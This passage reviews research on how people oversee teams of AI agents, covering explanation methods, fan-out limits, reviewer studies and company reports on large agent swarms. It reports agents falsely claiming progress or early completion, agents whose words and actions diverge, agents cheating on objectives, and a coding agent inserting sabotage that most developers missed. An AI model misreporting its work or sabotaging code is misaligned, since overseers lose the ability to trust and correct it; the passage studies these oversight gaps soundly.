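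A single picture of all the routes often can't show that the robots don't collide. Suppose robot 1 moves through squares A, B, C and D while robot 2 moves through F, G, H and B. The lines meet at B, although robot 1 is there at step 2 and robot 2 at step 4. Kottinger and colleagues therefore divide the plan into time segments and draw each one separately. Their program extends each segment step by step until one robot reaches a place that another has already visited in that segment, then starts a new one. Here, the first picture covers steps 1 to 3 and the second begins at step 4. No lines cross in either picture, so the supervisor can see that the robots don't collide.

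This procedure always finds the smallest number of pictures for a given plan, but some plans need many. Kottinger and colleagues let the user set a limit, and their planner looks for routes that stay within it. In one example, two robots followed each other closely through a corridor, which took three pictures to explain. With a limit of two, one robot waited until the other was well ahead, which made the plan longer but easier to check.

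Finding such plans also takes more computation. For three robots in a hallway, the planner took about 4 seconds on average with no limit on the number of pictures. When the whole plan had to fit into one picture, it took 29 seconds and found a solution in 93.5% of attempts. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022) explain in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* that the problem is NP-hard even for two robots moving around a network of fixed locations, whereas ordinary route planning for two robots is not. Their faster planner takes about as long as one that ignores explanations, but it isn't guaranteed to find a solution when one exists.

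Kottinger and colleagues argue that the pictures are easy to check because the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of vision. The 2020 work did not test this with supervisors. The pictures can show only that the robots won't collide, not why robot 2 is going to B.

### An agent that announces its current task

A simpler approach, called status-based explanation, is for an agent to announce what it is doing. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook and serve soup together. One part of the agent chose among twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and another part carried out the choice. The announcements came directly from these choices, so they accurately reflected what the agent was trying to do at that moment.

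The 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds. One group read the announcements on the screen, another heard them, and a third had a silent agent. Participants who received announcements scored 114 points on average, compared with 125 for the silent group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scores of those who received announcements rose faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either and may partly reflect their lower starting scores. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

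One large effect was on participants' working bond with the agent. On a seven-point scale, those who heard the announcements rated it 3.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those with a silent agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a spoken "I'll get the soup" sounds like a promise. But the agent chose its subtask again at every step and could drop it a moment later. One participant who read the messages noticed the agent announcing one action and then doing another. Several readers said they hadn't noticed the messages until later rounds, which may be why text did less harm. However, the audio group had only ten people, and the uneven quality of the computer-generated voice could also have lowered their ratings.

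Participants described what the announcements lacked. One said that the agent cooperated, since it worked toward the shared goal and announced its next action, but that they could not coordinate. The participant had no way to tell the agent to act differently and would have liked to divide the tasks. Another wanted the agent to notice a person's mistake and suggest a correction, for instance by asking them to get out of the way.

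Better wording would not have solved these problems, because the agent had no plan beyond its current step and no model of its partner's intentions. It therefore had no division of labour to explain and no basis for correcting an error. An agent that makes commitments, as in Decker and Lesser's method, would have something more dependable to announce. The study involved one agent and a human teammate, so it doesn't show how an overseer would cope with announcements from twenty agents at once.

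### Explaining how agents reached a result

Announcements and task diagrams show who does what, but not how much more a user should trust a result when several agents agree on it. In the position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) propose "coordination explanations" for this purpose. These would describe how the system divided the task, whether the agents worked independently or relied on the same sources, and how they resolved disagreements.

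People may trust a result because several agents agreed on it or because the agent that produced it has a specialist's title. Jang and Sundar want to counter both mental shortcuts. If three agents approved a revenue figure, an explanation of how the agents coordinated might show that all three are copies of one model and read the same filing. Before the run, users could also see the planned division of work and add an agent to check the facts.

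Two other types of explanation would accompany it. Action-process explanations list which agent did what, in what order and with which tools. Uncertainty explanations identify assumptions and weak sources. Jang and Sundar warn that too much explanation can overwhelm people and that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, so they suggest letting users choose what to see and when.

They report no experiment and call for user studies. Even before such a study, a system would need data on how often agents make the same mistakes to state truthfully that they are independent, and the agents' traces don't show this. A label such as "checked by three independent agents" could strengthen the shortcut that the explanation is meant to counter.

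### Language-model teams and open-ended tasks

Boggess and colleagues' method relies on conditions that robots on a grid can meet. The designer knows the full list of tasks in advance, a reward signals when an agent has finished one, and the team can easily repeat the mission a hundred times. A team of language-model agents building a product may invent tasks as it goes. Whether a task is finished can be a matter of opinion, and a second run may be expensive and take a different course. Agents also repeat steps, which was the most common failure in Cemri and colleagues' collection, and the diagram algorithm can't represent repetition unless someone labels each attempt separately.

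Saying "may" when the program is uncertain could still be useful. Suppose the program drew a diagram from A's and B's logs in the renamed-field case. No shared task would connect the two agents, so an answer about when B's program works would list A's renaming as a condition that may matter. That would help an overseer find the problem, provided the list didn't also include everything else A did that day.

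To explain the failure, the overseer needs to know which version of the database layout B relied on, as well as the order of steps. B finished its program after A renamed the field, yet still used the old name. *GRADE* (2026) draws one layer of links for the order of steps and another for what each step relied on. It notes that MetaGPT's design fixes which kind of document a role reads, but not which revision a particular step used. Splitting a plan into segments has the same problem. Two robots are safe if they visit a place at different times, but an agent that reads a field before another agent changes it may carry the outdated information into every later segment.

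Drawing reliable graphs from language-model traces is an unsolved problem. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a tool that lets users tell exact links from those a model has guessed. Its developers had no reference set of correct dependencies to measure accuracy against, and found that asking a model to work out the dependencies from full traces doesn't scale. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) infer a hidden partial order from several traces of the same procedure, such as setting up cloud servers. They use it to save time and tokens, not to explain anything to people.

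An orchestrator's plan can serve as a ready-made diagram of the team's work. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that displays the plan as a graph of subtasks and the data that passes between them. Users can edit the graph before or during the run. A study with 13 people from an industrial research laboratory compared two ways of editing it. Participants saw the graph in both cases, so the study did not test whether seeing it improves understanding.

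*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its tool summarises a run at three levels: the team's overall plans and how they changed, the steps taken for each part of a plan, and the raw log. Twelve people who had built agent teams each spent 20 minutes looking for failures with the tool and 20 minutes with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the tool and 2.25 with the log, and were more confident in their findings with the tool. It helped most in finding poor planning and skipped steps, which are hard to see from individual actions.

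No answer key existed for these runs, so some of the extra failures may have been false alarms. Participants also agreed more when they used the tool. Of the failures reported for a run, 58% were found by all three people who examined it with the tool, compared with 20% with the log. Participants may have been right more often with the tool, or it may have drawn their attention to the same places.

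Much of the summary comes from asking the agents about their own progress, which is risky because they can misreport it. One participant noticed that the agents had reported progress when they had only found the same web page again. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found systematic mismatches in strategic games between what language-model agents say, what they believe about their opponents, and what they do.

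Sheng and colleagues ran all their tests on a team with an orchestrator, whose messages already contained the plan. They expect decentralised teams to be harder to summarise because planning and action are mixed. One solution they suggest is an observer agent that pieces the plan together from low-level records. The overseer would then have to decide how far to trust the observer.

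## Supervising many agents at once: experiments and field trials

A summary of an agent team's work is of little use to an overseer who has no time to read it. More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers began measuring how many machines one person can handle. Developers who run several coding agents at once now face the same question.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend with the robot before leaving it alone again. The number of robots that one person can operate is called the fan-out:

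fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 3 minutes of its overseer's time. During those 12 minutes, the overseer can attend to 12 / 3 = 4 other such agents, so one person can supervise five in total, a fan-out of five.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the overseer no spare time and works only if the agents need attention at evenly spaced moments. If two agents stop at once, one has to wait. Overseers also need time to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes two minutes, each visit lasts five, and the fan-out falls to 12 / 5 + 1 = 3.4, or three agents.

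People spend much of the interaction time reading and deciding, which is hard to time directly. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore calculated interaction effort from measurements of how many robots people could operate and how long the robots stayed active. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model that they found more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

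### What dependencies do to the formula

The formula treats neglect time as a fixed property of each agent. That is reasonable for robots searching separate fields, but when tasks depend on each other, an agent's neglect time also depends on its teammates.

Take the same agents, which each stop for instructions five times per hour of work. Now suppose that each teammate also makes a change about once an hour that forces the overseer to redirect the agent. If these interruptions occur at random, their rates add up:

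| Agents in the team | Interruptions per hour of an agent's work | Average neglect time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 minutes | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.6 minutes | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 minutes | 3.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.7 minutes | 3.2 |

The overseer can keep up only while the fan-out is at least as large as the team, so the limit drops from five agents to three. A fourth agent would need attention and would interrupt the other three more often. Dependencies can also lengthen each visit, because the overseer may have to read agent A's trace before answering agent B's question. If a visit takes six minutes instead of three, the limit is two agents. These rates are invented, but such interruptions reduce the number of agents a person can handle.

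B's work stopped being acceptable at 10:06, when A renamed the field, which ended B's neglect time. But B didn't stop or ask for help, and nothing alerted the overseer. Fan-out can show whether a person has enough time to respond to agents, but not whether they will notice that a response is needed.

### Showing supervisors the plan, the reasons and the forecast

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a system should show its supervisor. It is called the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, and it has three levels:

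1. what the agent is doing now, with its goal and plan
2. why it is doing this, including the constraints it has considered
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

The levels match three stages of situation awareness, which are noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

The main experiments on this model predate language-model agents. In one, published by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues in 2016, participants directed a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. A planning agent recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants completed one block of missions with the first level of information, one with the first two levels and one with all three.

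Their decisions improved as they saw more levels. They also trusted the agent more, while neither their workload nor their response times increased. Previous studies had found that extra transparency improved decisions but made people slower and busier, so these drawbacks probably depend on how the display presents the information.

This is good evidence that reasons and forecasts help a person judge a plan. However, a single planner had produced the plan for all the vehicles, so its explanation could cover the whole group. In a team of separate agents, each would report only its own view. B could truthfully report that it was writing the texting program, that it had used `phone` because the database contained that name, and that it expected the program to work. That report would include all three levels, but its forecast would be wrong. A forecast for the team has to combine B's reasons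 with A's plan.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field trials of one-person supervision come from OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to develop swarms of robots for use in cities. At its final exercise in November 2021, one team deployed about a hundred flying and ground robots under a single "swarm commander". Julie Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload and reported the results in 2023.

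The commander used a virtual-reality display to choose tactics, such as surveying a building, and where to apply them. Software then assigned robots to each tactic, and the robots navigated on their own. If the swarm was carrying out four tactics, the commander had roughly four activities to follow instead of a hundred robots.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from several components, including mental, visual and physical effort. The estimates frequently exceeded their threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. One person can therefore direct a hundred robots in the field, though not always comfortably. These results come from a trained commander on one team, and a commander can finish a mission without knowing what every robot did or why.

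This arrangement also depended on reliable tactics. Designers had defined them in advance, so the commander could expect a survey to proceed in much the same way each time. Language-model agents are less predictable, because they can choose their own tools and sources and create further agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that when such agents delegate work to each other, supervisors have more to follow and less time to intervene. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess whether people can supervise these systems, partly because that requires experiments with human operators.

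### Several coding agents at once

Unlike the swarm commander, developers who run several coding agents often have to answer each agent's questions and check its work. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of such agents. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time, and none ran more than eight, except one who sometimes sent small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud. Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One who had let agents' work overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

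Long and colleagues then built a tool to help, also called ParallelPilot. Before the agents start, a language model looks for dependencies among the tasks and proposes an order. In one example, two tasks alter the same file, so the tool schedules them one after the other. It also finds that a set of tests depends on another task's result. In the case of the renamed field, a check like this might have linked B's program to A's task before anyone began. While the agents work, a dashboard shows which are running, finished or waiting for an answer, and the tool keeps a short summary of each session.

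Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried the tool. Each spent up to 20 minutes on one project with the tool and up to 20 minutes on another without it. Each project had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order. The table gives the main averages.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
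| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Understanding of dependencies (1–7) | 3.44 | 5.50 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Participants noticed much more often that an agent needed them, but they didn't feel better able to correct it. When Long and colleagues asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

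Participants' comments suggest this may have happened because the dashboard saved them some of the work that had kept them familiar with the code. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched to that agent, and some said this refreshed their memory. One participant described letting the dashboard do this work as "giving up my internal representation", and another was less inclined to inspect the code when the plan showed what came next.

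The study measured how much work people finished but didn't measure how well they checked it. Participants didn't have to review or merge the code, and the researchers confirmed only that each reported task corresponded to a real change. Participants also got planning, logging and monitoring together, so the extra output may have come more from the automatic plan than from the dashboard. Although the agents worked on one product, they were only loosely a team, because they didn't message each other and the developer acted as orchestrator.

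Kitano and colleagues, whom Long and colleagues cite, ran a trial that comes closer to a real team. They built a dashboard for AI agents that coordinated with each other on research, and ran three agents for six weeks. Even with three, users could not manage the amount of information, so the designers began to sort the agents' traces into categories.

Other designers are building interfaces for larger groups of agents. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Users can group agents into teams that share files, and can open a timeline or activity feed for any desk. This makes each agent easier to follow, but doesn't make it easier to see how one agent's work affects another's. In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) proposes displaying the team's goals in a hierarchy and flagging conflicts between agents. Zhou also observes that most research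 on agent teams has focused on the technology for coordinating them, not on how users oversee them.

### Checking hard and missing the defect

Even one agent can be difficult to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a single coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in another two, and had a hidden fault but passed the tests in the remaining two. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

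One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges and refunds. The agent's program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge didn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in the 71 hidden-fault tasks with a recorded outcome:

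| Stage reached | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could expose the fault | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, for a total of 28. Nearly everyone checked something, but much of this checking could not have revealed the fault. In five cases, people had the evidence on their screens and misread it.

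Participants were also confident in most of the tasks they failed, giving a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks for which they rated their confidence. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who caught one hidden fault and missed the other generally rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. An organisation judging whether a review was adequate may therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" than "Are you confident?"

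Activity was also a poor guide. Participants who fixed the fault spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into repairing the code after they found the problem.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task with failing tests. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

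Success also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% does not estimate how often developers catch faults in general. But the stages apply to teams too, and with more agents there are more checks that look sensible but reveal nothing. For example, an overseer of A, B and C could read all three traces, rerun C's tests and ask B to check its program, and still never compare the field name in the program with the one in the database.

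*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with an agent that operates a computer on a user's behalf. People reading the agent's long action log missed small errors that had large effects. They could also trust the result too much when the overall process looked reasonable. They wanted a short overview with details they could open, much like the three-level summaries that Sheng and colleagues tested on agent teams.

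### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi attribute such lapses to how companies design and use agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, they argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more an automatic system does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

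They argue that current agents make this worse in several ways. The agents ask for permission so often that people approve out of habit. Users stop doing the underlying work and lose the skill to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, that model may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than right.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose ways for developers and employers to support human reviewers. Developers could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, ask them what evidence would change their mind, or group related actions into a single review. Employers could schedule breaks and rotations, have people regularly do the work without AI, and avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from quick approval. They could also plant errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers are still paying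 attention, although this is a form of workplace surveillance and staff may learn to look only for the planted errors.

The experiments support part of this argument. The hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were planted errors of this kind, and they revealed lapses that confidence and visible activity did not. An obvious failure seemed to have only a short-lived effect, which suggests that reminders would have to be repeated. ParallelPilot's users reported losing touch with the code within a single session, which fits the warning that removing effort can also remove understanding.

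There is less evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting harm to people's abilities. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely largely on studies of older automation and chatbots, and on users' own accounts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants improved over a short period, fixing 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Those who had used AI agents more were no worse at finding the faults than those who had used them less. Neither result rules out a decline over months or years.

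Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations help only people who still have the attention and skill to examine them. They concede that users may dislike tools that slow them down. This is a serious practical difficulty, because 14 of the 16 participants in Long and colleagues' study preferred the tool that reduced their effort, and one of the other two worried about "giving up control". The evidence so far favours testing these supports, but it doesn't show which of them work for people who supervise agent teams.

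### Is ten the limit?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, argues that people can keep agents under control only in small groups, "perhaps fewer than ten". He says no person or group could keep track of everything a larger number of agents do, so governments should outlaw large swarms. Davenport gives no data to support this limit. His examples include groups of 1,200 and about 10,000 agents, which are too large to show whether people start to lose control at ten, fifty or five hundred.

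A limit of ten agents looks too generous if keeping track means knowing everything the agents are doing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the hidden faults even with one agent and a short program. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even after a warning. Three research agents produced more information than their users could manage. In *Human guided agentic research*, a researcher reports that colleagues already struggle with "just a handful of agents" and fail to notice when those agents cheat on their objectives. A limit of ten would not solve any of these problems.

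If keeping track means directing the work and stepping in when necessary, a limit of ten can be too strict. The OFFSET commander managed about a hundred robots by supervising tactics, and one developer sent isolated problems to 20 agents. The fan-out formula also gives high numbers for independent work. If each agent runs for two hours and then needs five minutes of attention, one overseer could in principle handle 120 / 5 + 1 = 25 agents. Two overseers could handle twice as many by dividing the agents between them. But if the agents' tasks depended on each other, the overseers would also have to coordinate, and each could miss a conflict between one of their own agents and one of their colleague's.

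Davenport argues more convincingly that large groups of agents can exceed what humans are able to monitor. A team of a hundred has 4,950 pairs of agents that might affect each other, 110 times as many as a team of ten. The swarm commander could ignore most of these pairs because the robots' software kept their interactions within known limits. Nothing guarantees such limits when language-model agents write to shared files, and an overseer who watches only group-level summaries has to trust whatever produces them. Davenport doubts that agents can reliably monitor each other, and notes that Google DeepMind researchers who favour this approach say that how to do it is an unsolved problem.

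The number of agents alone is therefore a poor basis for a legal limit. Twenty agents fixing unrelated bugs may be easier to oversee than three that share a database. A better test of Davenport's claim would vary the number of agents separately from the number of dependencies between them. It would also plant a fault that can't be detected from any single agent's trace, and record whether overseers find it in time to intervene.

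## Large agent teams in use: developers' reports and interviews

Some developers already run teams far larger than the ten agents Davenport would allow. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how they did it. Their accounts cover real projects that lasted days or weeks, and some include failures that outsiders would never have seen. But all three companies sell AI models or tools and choose what they publish, so while their successful runs show that something is possible, we can't tell from them how often it works.

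### How Cursor's agents built a browser

In January 2026, Cursor announced that its agents had written a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) and a longer follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describe how the team's organisation changed during the project.

Lin began with a single agent, which lost track of its work and often reported success long before it had finished. Lin then had an agent draw up a graph of the major tasks and their dependencies, and manually started other agents on those tasks. These agents got more done, but they couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

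In the first real team, all the agents had equal status. They coordinated through one shared file, where each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent was supposed to lock the file before changing it. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin gave them a tool for waiting on a particular teammate's work, but they rarely used it.

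Optimistic concurrency reduced the delays, but no agent was responsible for anything large, so they all avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The code kept changing without much progress.

Lin then introduced separate roles. A planner set out the approach, a lead agent was responsible for carrying it out, and workers did the individual tasks. At the end of each round, a judge decided whether the team needed another round. The roles solved most of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the team couldn't adapt the plan to problems that came up halfway through.

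Next, Lin gave the planner's job to the lead agent and removed the judge. The lead agent now had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the work complete too early. Lin concluded that the agent had too many roles at once.

The final design divides the planning as well. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can create subplanners of its own. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each works on its own copy of the code and then sends the planner that requested the task a single report, which includes any concerns or unexpected findings.

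In the renamed-field example, A and B would be workers that did not know about each other. A's report could include the new name, and the planner could then create a task to correct B's program. But if A and B worked for different subplanners, the new name would have to reach a planner above both, and that planner would have to realise that it mattered to B.

### Letting some errors through

Cursor's team originally included an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for its approval. Lin removed it and let the workers merge their own changes.

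Lin also stopped requiring the code to be completely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes). Under that rule, a single typing error could halt the whole team, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Without the rule, the code nearly always contained some errors, but their number stayed small and steady because other agents soon fixed them. Lin suggests that an agent should regularly copy the code and clean up the copy before release.

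This approach suits errors that agents can detect quickly. If a worker misspells a function's name, the program won't compile, and the next agent that tries to build it will notice. The renamed field is harder to catch, because B's program could compile and pass C's tests on the practice database. Adding agents doesn't help unless at least one has a check that reveals the fault.

### What "working" meant

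Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Sceptics soon noticed that the project's automatic checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor added them within days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison was impressed, but didn't expect projects like this to compete with Chrome any time soon. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman much the same.

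The main run lasted about a week and produced more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin gives a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, but in an interview with Willison recalled about 2,000 agents working at once and "thousands of commits per hour". The project's public history contained nearly 30,000 commits at the time. Even if they all came from that week, the average was below 180 an hour, so the peak rate can't have been typical.

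Cursor also tried the method on other projects, including, according to The Decoder, an unfinished Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines of code and an Excel clone with 1.6 million. These line counts don't measure the quality of the code. In another run, agents spent more than three weeks converting part of Cursor's own product to a different programming framework. The result passed early automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

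Once the browser run had started, it needed no human intervention. People influenced it mainly through their instructions, which they revised between runs. When they asked the agents to implement web standards, the agents spent time on features that few sites use. The agents also neglected the browser's speed until the instructions mentioned it and the system enforced time limits. The first version's design could not grow into a full browser, which Lin attributes to a poor initial specification.

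Nobody could have reviewed the code as the agents wrote it. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At 30 lines a minute, reading a million lines would take about 14 forty-hour weeks.

Lin's team instead kept timestamped records of every message, action and command output, and searched them with Cursor's own AI tools. Serious problems tended to recur across many agents, which made them easier to find. For example, the logs showed that agents were delaying each other by running the same version-control command at the same time. Searching for repeated patterns is a good way to find faults in an agent team's design, but it is less likely to catch a harmful combination of actions that occurs only once, such as one agent renaming a field four minutes after another looked it up.

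Cognition, another company that builds coding agents, is more sceptical of such teams. Cognition's Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that large groups of agents writing code in parallel are still little used in practice. Parallel agents make unstated choices about style and unusual cases, and those choices can conflict. The arrangements that work at Cognition let several agents contribute ideas but allow only one to make changes at a time. This avoids many conflicts but gives up much of the speed that Cursor wanted.

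### Comparing the large teams

The teams that Anthropic and OpenAI have described differ from Cursor's in both size and organisation.

| Team | Agents at once | Who divided the work | How the team handled clashes | What people relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system (2025) | Usually a lead agent and 3–5 others | The lead agent | The lead agent combined the findings | Test questions and human testers |
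| Cursor's browser (2026) | Hundreds, or about 2,000 at the peak | Planners | Workers merged changes and fixed errors later | Logs and trial of the product |
| Anthropic's compiler (2026) | 16 | Each agent chose its own tasks | Locks on tasks; agents merged changes | Automatic tests |
| OpenAI's mathematics run (2026) | About 10,000 in the successful group | People assigned questions to groups | Not disclosed | A computer-checked proof |

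#### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial team. A lead agent divided a user's question among subagents, which searched the web in parallel. The lead agent then combined their findings, and another agent added the citations. The subagents sometimes duplicated each other's work, though they couldn't overwrite it because they didn't edit a shared document. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others investigated the same current supply chains. The developers taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. They also told it how many subagents to use, because early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question.

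In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. But teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. The team may therefore have had nearly four times the single agent's computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of teamwork. Anthropic also reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate web-research benchmark.

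A language model graded the team's answers for accuracy, completeness and quality of sources. This grading missed the agents' preference for websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers, but human testers noticed it.

Users complained that agents had missed obvious information, but until the developers added full tracing, they couldn't tell whether the cause was a poor query, a bad source or a broken tool. They also monitored patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions without reading the contents of users' conversations. This protects privacy, but it could hide a fault like the renamed field, which depends on what an agent read.

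#### A compiler without an orchestrator

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents because it had too many dependencies. By February 2026, one of its researchers had used 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

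There was no orchestrator, and the agents didn't message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and then submitted its own. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

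This resembles the arrangement that failed at Cursor, but Carlini's agents had a separate lock for each task, whereas Cursor's competed for a lock on one shared file. Carlini also had a large set of automatic tests, so an agent could choose a failing test and work on it without anyone else defining the task. The two projects also used different models, so it is unclear from the reports which difference mattered most.

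Carlini's method stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different fault. Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of those with GCC instead. This let the agents look for different faults.

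Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. Testing either file alone did not reveal these faults, as in the example of the two random bits, so the agents had to test combinations of files.

Carlini put most of his effort into these tests because he thought agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were wrong. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and stricter automatic checks only partly solved this. The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini worried that passing tests make it easy to assume a job is finished, and that programmers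 may release software they have never personally verified.

#### Ten thousand agents and a proof

The largest of these teams worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, because a smooth flow can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages.

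People divided the work at the highest level, asking some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could communicate only within their own group. After a smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, people moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

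OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, or what they did when they disagreed. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 7,500 hours to read everything they sent. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message, so much of their reasoning probably never appeared in the messages, and reading them all might not be enough to follow the work.

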